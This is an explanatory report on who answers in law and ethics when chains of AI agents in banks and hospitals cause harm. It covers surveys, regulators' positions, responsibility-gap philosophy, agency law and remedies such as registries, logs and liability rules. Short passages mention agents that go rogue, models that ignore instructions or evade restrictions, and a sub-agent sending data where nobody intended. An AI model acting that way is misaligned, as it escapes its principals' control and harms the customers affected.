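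Nearly all firms (94%) had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. The firms were answering a regulator, so they had reason to be accurate but also to look well organised. But according to Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, the examples of good and poor practice that the FCA drew from its own supervisory work and published a week before the survey pointed to weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

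### Why other surveys give such different numbers

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to the news site CIO Dive. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a global survey in which only around 21% of financial firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. Much of the difference probably comes from what each survey counted.

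| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK regulators, 2024 | Uses of AI with fully autonomous decisions | 2% |
| UK regulators, 2026 | Firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | Firms with agents that give them autonomy | 93% |

The first result of 2% is a share of AI uses and the second is a share of firms, so together they don't show that nothing changed in two years. The 93% would be easier to reconcile with the regulators' figures if it included agents that act within fixed rules. An agent that sends payment reminders on a schedule has some autonomy, but it is not comparable to one that refuses loans.

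Companies that sell security or governance products have also asked who owns agents, but their results deserve more caution. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) collects several of them. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, surveyed 300 business leaders in February 2026, and only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. Research on failure attribution suggests that some of these confident respondents are mistaken. Arkose also reported that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it observed on websites carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. This is one of the few figures on what happens when an agent reaches another company, but it relies on Arkose's own classification and covers website visits, not delegated tasks.

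A Cloud Security Alliance research note, also cited by Stojan, draws on several vendor-sponsored surveys to report that 43% of organisations use shared accounts for agents, 31% let agents work under a human user's identity, and 68% cannot reliably distinguish agents' actions from people's in their logs. The note is labelled as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, and the surveys used different methods, so the exact percentages mean little. But if sharing accounts or identities is at all common, it undermines the records that several laws rely on, much as a shared password undermines a signature under Part 11.

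Evidence on inventories is thinner still. Jai Dargan, whose company Hydden sells tools for managing identities, told Stojan that almost nobody asks who owns each agent and what it can access. More usefully, he noted that companies often review access rights every quarter, whereas an agent may exist for only a minute. A bank's list of agents could be accurate on the first day of each quarter and still omit the one that handled a particular application. *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* (Moore, 2026) reports IBM research that also found British businesses divided over where responsibility for AI lies, but IBM has a commercial interest too, since it sells AI governance software.

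### What firms tell regulators

Firms have been more candid about agent chains when regulators asked for their views. UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), a submission from a trade body with about 300 members, lists liability among the areas that most need clarity. It says that a flaw in one agent can spread to others and make it hard to establish where the failure began, and that no clear frameworks exist for determining liability within such chains. UK Finance's members also report that suppliers may not provide enough documentation for a bank to validate their products, and that banks might struggle to get large technology companies to accept contractual terms. These problems are a practical objection to rules that expect F to know and control what G and K do.

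UK Finance nevertheless asked regulators to discuss the existing rules with industry before issuing new guidance. Its members presumably want certainty without additional duties. UK Finance also wants technology companies to take more responsibility, which would benefit banks, so its submission is better evidence of where banks see a problem than of who should be responsible.

The DRCF (2026) summarises similar concerns from its meetings with a wider group of firms, including Salesforce and Skyscanner. Participants said that responsibility fragments when other companies' agents work inside a firm's systems, and that agents act faster than firms can review them. They suggested checks on an agent's identity, different tiers of accountability and a clear "issuer of record", presumably a company that would take responsibility for each agent. They also proposed ending an agent's authority once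 its purpose is achieved, for example when a customer who wanted a mortgage has one. This would limit how long an agent could keep acting on an old instruction, but K's sub-agent made its mistake within seconds of receiving a valid instruction.

### A named owner and an empty log

The survey answers and the usage data can both be correct about the same firm. Firm F could tell the Bank of England that it has an accountable person for AI, and name its head of retail lending in the documents that the Senior Managers Regime requires. Its logs could also show that an employee switched off approvals in March and that nobody had interrupted the orchestrator since. The head of retail lending would still be accountable, but the logs would contain no sign that anyone was in charge day to day. A small firm without a named owner might still have an employee who reads every refusal.

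Regulators could find out how often this happens by randomly sampling a hundred agent actions from a firm's records. For each action, they would ask the firm to name the accountable human, then ask that person whether they had known the agent existed and how they could have stopped it. This would take more work than a questionnaire, but a firm that could not answer these questions for a random sample probably could not answer them after a complaint either.

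Even that test would start from actions the firm had recorded, so it would miss work that a supplier's agent passed on to a company the firm had never heard of. There is still no good estimate of how common such hand-overs are or how many companies a typical chain involves. The usage data also do not show how many interruptions prevented harm, because a user may stop an agent that was right. There seem to be no figures comparable to the British financial surveys for drug manufacturers and hospitals, where an unattended agent could do the most serious damage.

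## Arguments about whether delegation leaves a gap in responsibility

Firm F, a bank, may have named its head of retail lending as the accountable person while its logs record no human intervention. Regulators would say the bank is responsible for the refused loan. Some philosophers would say that perhaps nobody is, and others would expect a junior employee to take the blame. They disagree partly because "responsibility" can mean having to pay or deserving blame, and it can be much easier to tell who has to pay than whom to blame.

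### The organisation answers, however autonomous the agent

The DRCF argued in its March 2026 foresight paper that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility to comply with the law. The paper was for discussion only and did not state official policy. On 30 October, the forum's four regulators issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for consumers. The DRCF (2026) told ministers in a letter of 16 November what the regulators expect of companies that bring such agents to market.

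The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), one of the four regulators, gives the clearest version. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Hodge (2026) reports in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* that the ICO takes the same position on personal data. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes a similar position at the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but adds that criminal hacking laws may not extend as far.

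On this view, F must deal with the complaint from the applicant who was refused the loan, because F used the orchestrator to decide. It makes no difference whether a clerk at F or an agent at K misfiled the salary, and nobody has to find K first. This position is hard to fault for the duty to comply and the duty to pay.

According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, the hard part is deciding which legal person should be liable. The DRCF expects this to get harder because, if agents combine datasets without human involvement, organisations may be unable to tell which of them is the controller, and consumers may not know where to complain. Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that the ICO is raising with the government the difficulty of reconciling current methods of training large AI models with data protection law.

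Personal agents also weaken the comparison with an employee. Suppose the applicant used her own agent to apply, and that agent misstated her salary. She is not a business that hired staff or vetted a supplier. The company that sold her the agent may owe her duties under consumer law, but the bank's responsibility for its own agents would not cover this mistake.

### Whether responsibility can disappear

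The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". It is fair to blame someone for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had enough control over it. The maker of a conventional machine usually meets both conditions. But a machine that keeps learning can develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, so blaming either would be unfair, and the machine cannot take the blame.

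K's sub-agent is a weak example of such a machine. Nobody at K could have predicted that it would misfile this salary, but K could have estimated how often it misfiles salaries by testing it on transactions whose correct category was already known. K chose to sell the results without a warning, and G chose to rely on them. Matthias's argument applies better to a combination of agents that first came together while an application was pending, because nobody had a chance to test it. Even then, somebody decided to release an orchestrator that could create untested combinations.

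Herbosch observes in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so wider use will inevitably cause some harm. The law has never required a company to foresee each mistake before it must pay for one. Philosophers have also objected that blame is only part of responsibility. In 2021, Daniel Tigard argued that technology creates no gap, because people can still demand explanations, repairs and better conduct in future. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci took a middle position the same year and described four gaps, which may each need a different remedy: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm.

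In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different problem, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson still wanted to hold individuals responsible for what they had contributed, including their failure to correct a bad process, rather than blame the organisation as a whole or automatically blame the person at the top.

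In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in software, design and testing. She identified three further barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. She considered these barriers avoidable and supported higher standards of care and strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault.

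The changed dose resembles the Therac-25 accidents because people at K, G and the hospital could each have prevented it with a simple check or limit. Under Thompson's approach, the people behind each omission would be responsible for it, and the carelessness of others alone would not excuse them.

The refused loan is harder, because everyone may have taken reasonable care. K's error rate may have been low, G may have tested K's results, and F may have rechecked a sample of refusals. Nobody would then be culpable for the mistake. This gap is real but tolerable if the bank corrects the decision and compensates the applicant, because punishing a careful employee would not help her. It would be much worse if F, G and K had each assumed that another company was checking for misfiled salaries. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a similar problem from a recent academic framework,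 a "responsibility cascade" in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of an agent's work.

### A name without control

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that the wrong person could be held responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, despite having little control over it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in a situation they had rarely practised.

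Office workers describe something similar. SmarterArticles reports a study in which Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI to support decisions. In one arrangement, the system approved or refused a loan and the employee had to explain the result to the customer. The researchers call these employees "explainers-of-record". They needed reasons they could give customers and a way to report circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. Without these, they had to defend decisions they could not change or fully explain. The sample was small, and the researchers did not interview the managers who had bought the systems.

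Senior staff can be in this position too. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports that 52% of technology leaders surveyed by the software vendor 8x8 held the chief information officer accountable for agents' errors, even when others had control. A job title is therefore a poor way to judge whether blame is fair. F's head of retail lending is not a crumple zone if they can switch off the orchestrator and decide which suppliers it may use. The employee who reads the refusal to the applicant almost certainly is one if the bank disciplines them for the refusal.

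Among the people the five bodies of law identify, a quality manager who signs for a batch based on an agent's summary is probably more exposed to this than a British senior manager, because the regulator has to prove that the senior manager failed to take reasonable steps.

### The developer behind the model

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, places the main gaps in liability with particular parties, especially the developers of AI models. Suppose K's sub-agent runs on a general-purpose model from M, a fifth company alongside F, G, K and the orchestrator's vendor. M has no contract with the bank or the applicant, and K can probably recover little from M if M's terms limit its liability. Yet M might be the only company that could stop the model from making the same mistake for thousands of other customers.

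A gap in responsibility would matter most where governments rely on lawsuits to control AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants litigation, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt US law covers agents that go rogue. Weil (2026) also thinks current law is inadequate, and proposes three changes in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* to make AI companies answer for their systems.

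Developers can reasonably object that penalising them for what others might do with a multipurpose tool would chill innovation. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, gave this warning in 2024, according to Zweifel-Keegan, when he dissented from the agency's action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The objection is strong in the case of the misfiled salary, because M did not know that anyone was using its model to sort bank transactions, and K could have found the error more easily. It is much weaker if the model tends to ignore instructions or evade restrictions, since M is better placed than its customers to test for that.

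### When a human agent appoints a subagent

Agency law has long dealt with onward delegation between people. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. Saylor Academy's *Relationships between Principal and Agent* explains that agents often have to appoint their own agents, with or without the principal's authority.

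Suppose F asks a property agent, G, to sell a repossessed house, and G brings in K to negotiate with buyers. Who answers to F depends on what F allowed.

| How K became involved | Does K's agreement with a buyer bind F? | Who answers to F for K's mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
| F allowed G to appoint a subagent | Yes, within the authority K received | G, and in US law K as well |
| F allowed G to choose another agent to work directly for F | Yes, within the authority K received | K, and G only if it breached its own duties, for example by choosing carelessly |
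| F did not allow G to appoint anyone | Usually not, unless F later approves or led the buyer to think K had authority | G |

English law more often treats a subagent as answerable only to the agent who appointed it, unless the principal agreed to a direct relationship. Under either system, when G uses a subagent, F can hold at least one party responsible, and G cannot avoid responsibility by saying that K did the work.

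Software does not fit this scheme because a legal agent must be a person, either human or an organisation. A program cannot consent to act for someone. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if it "reasonably believes" that the principal wishes it to act, and a program probably does not believe anything in this sense. It also owes no duty of loyalty and has no money to pay for a breach. American law therefore treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. A program can still make contracts for its user, and most US states have adopted a uniform law under which two companies' programs can conclude a contract even if no human reviewed what they did.

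G and K are companies, so they could be F's agent and subagent even if their software could not. But in the worked chain they only supply information and have no power to commit F to anything, so they are probably ordinary contractors. In that case, the rule that makes an agent responsible for its subagent would not automatically make G responsible for K. F would need G to promise in their contract to take that responsibility.

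Srinivasan (2026) argues that existing doctrines fail when agents choose one another. An employer is responsible for what an employee does at work, but here no human authorised the particular combination of agents. Product liability rules for the makers of component parts assume that somebody selected the parts in advance.

The argument about authority seems overstated. A principal who gives a human agent general permission to appoint others does not have to know each appointee's name, and F gave its orchestrator similar permission. But a human agent who uses this permission badly is personally answerable to the principal. When an orchestrator uses it badly, there is no party between F and K to hold answerable, so the law has to hold the vendor or F itself answerable instead.

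### Proposed remedies

| Remedy | Which of the four questions it helps to answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A registered human owner for each agent | Is a natural person named? | Keeping the register current, and possibly blaming someone without control |
| Duties to keep delegation records | Can records prove it? | Storage, loss of privacy and agreement on common standards |
| Strict or joint liability | Does the rule still reach a distant error? (For companies, not natural persons) | Higher prices, and fewer small suppliers |
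| Compulsory insurance | None directly, but it helps to ensure that someone can pay | Premiums for risks that insurers cannot yet measure well |
| Limits on onward delegation | Could they have known and intervened? | A smaller choice of suppliers and slower work |
| Legal personality for AI | None | Companies could shield themselves from claims |

#### A registered owner

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of 29 AI experts whether governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail, and 72% agreed. According to SmarterArticles, the accompanying article recommends naming an accountable human for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers, so that responsibility remains shared. SmarterArticles sees a tension between these recommendations, because a company can name someone far more easily than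 it can change how its suppliers behave.

US Senator Mark Warner proposes a federal registry of trusted AI agents and wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, who must put a client's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A registry would help a bank recognise K's agent, but it would not answer the first question unless each entry also named a human, who should be someone able to stop the agent. A Harvard group has suggested a test that depends less on paperwork, which would classify agents much as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, and make whoever controls an agent liable.

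#### Records of each hand-over

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log at every hand-over that shows which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. The US standards agency, NIST, made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. Srinivasan points out that much of the technology exists but no law requires companies to use it.

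Companies told the DRCF that monitoring every step of a multi-agent decision is impractical, and that they preferred to oversee outputs. This is a good argument against making people watch each step, but a weaker one against keeping a record that people would read only after a complaint. The DRCF also imagines "transparency agents" that would monitor transactions between other agents and maintain an audit trail. Such an agent would also need an accountable human, preferably one who does not work for the company it monitors.

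#### Strict or joint liability

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan notes that the law doesn't settle how several companies should share liability, and offers three options: joint liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible.

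Suppose the refused applicant can claim €6,000, and a court assigns 20% of the fault to F, 30% to G and 50% to K, which has gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, she receives €3,000. Under joint liability she can claim the whole €6,000 from F, which must then recover what it can from the others. Joint liability suits an agent chain better because the applicant does not have to know that K exists. The presumption against the orchestrator's developer would be unfair if F had told the orchestrator to use K, but reasonable if the product had chosen K from an open directory.

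The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. It also covers makers of defective components, and a victim can claim the full amount from any liable party. A patient harmed by the changed dose could therefore sue the maker of the orchestrator or of G's calculator. The refused applicant could not use the directive, because it covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases. It has since withdrawn the proposal, and AIhub, a website about AI research, lists the withdrawal among the signs of a retreat from regulation.

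#### Compulsory insurance

In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the Commission's proposal included neither. Insurance could work as it does under British law on self-driving cars, where the insurer generally pays the victim first and can then claim from whoever caused the accident. The European think tank interface regards a later British law, the Automated Vehicles Act, as a useful parallel for AI agents, because it moves liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers once the car is autonomous enough.

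If F had to insure its orchestrator, the insurer would have a financial reason to ask which suppliers the orchestrator could reach. But insurers need claims to be fairly independent, and a faulty update at K could affect customers of fifty banks on the same morning. Insurance also would not identify the person who should have noticed the problem.

#### Limits on onward delegation, and Singapore's framework

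Limits best address the third question, because somebody at F would have to approve K before the orchestrator could use it. The "liability firebreak" proposed by Tomašev and colleagues and the maximum chain length proposed in *Overlaying Governance* serve the same purpose. Limits would mainly hurt vendors who market their agents as able to find new services, and customers who would have benefited from a better service.

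Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, and Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for such systems. It asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before they use it, and to define when a human must approve its actions. It also recommends technical controls and training for users. Under it, F would decide in advance whether an agent may bring in a supplier without asking. The framework therefore helps with the third question, but it is voluntary, so a bank that ignored it would not break any new law.

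*Frontier and agentic AI* is a research paper, not official policy, from the Dubai Financial Services Authority, which supervises firms in Dubai's international financial centre. Its discussion of delegated authority separates what an agent can do and access from what its principal intended it to do. G's sub-agent could call K and had the data to send, but that does not show that anyone at F wanted it to send that data to K.

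#### Legal personality

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter the next year, and the European Commission did not take it up. The Law Commission's 2025 paper raised legal personality for AI as an option without recommending it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personality.

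Supporters of legal personhood for AI argue that a system with its own assets and insurance could pay for the harm it causes without a dispute over which human was at fault. A limited company can already hold assets and be sued, but it also has directors who can be disqualified or imprisoned. If K could turn its sub-agent into a legal person and give it €1,000, the applicant with a €6,000 claim might recover only that amount, and K would have less reason to check how the sub-agent sorts salaries.
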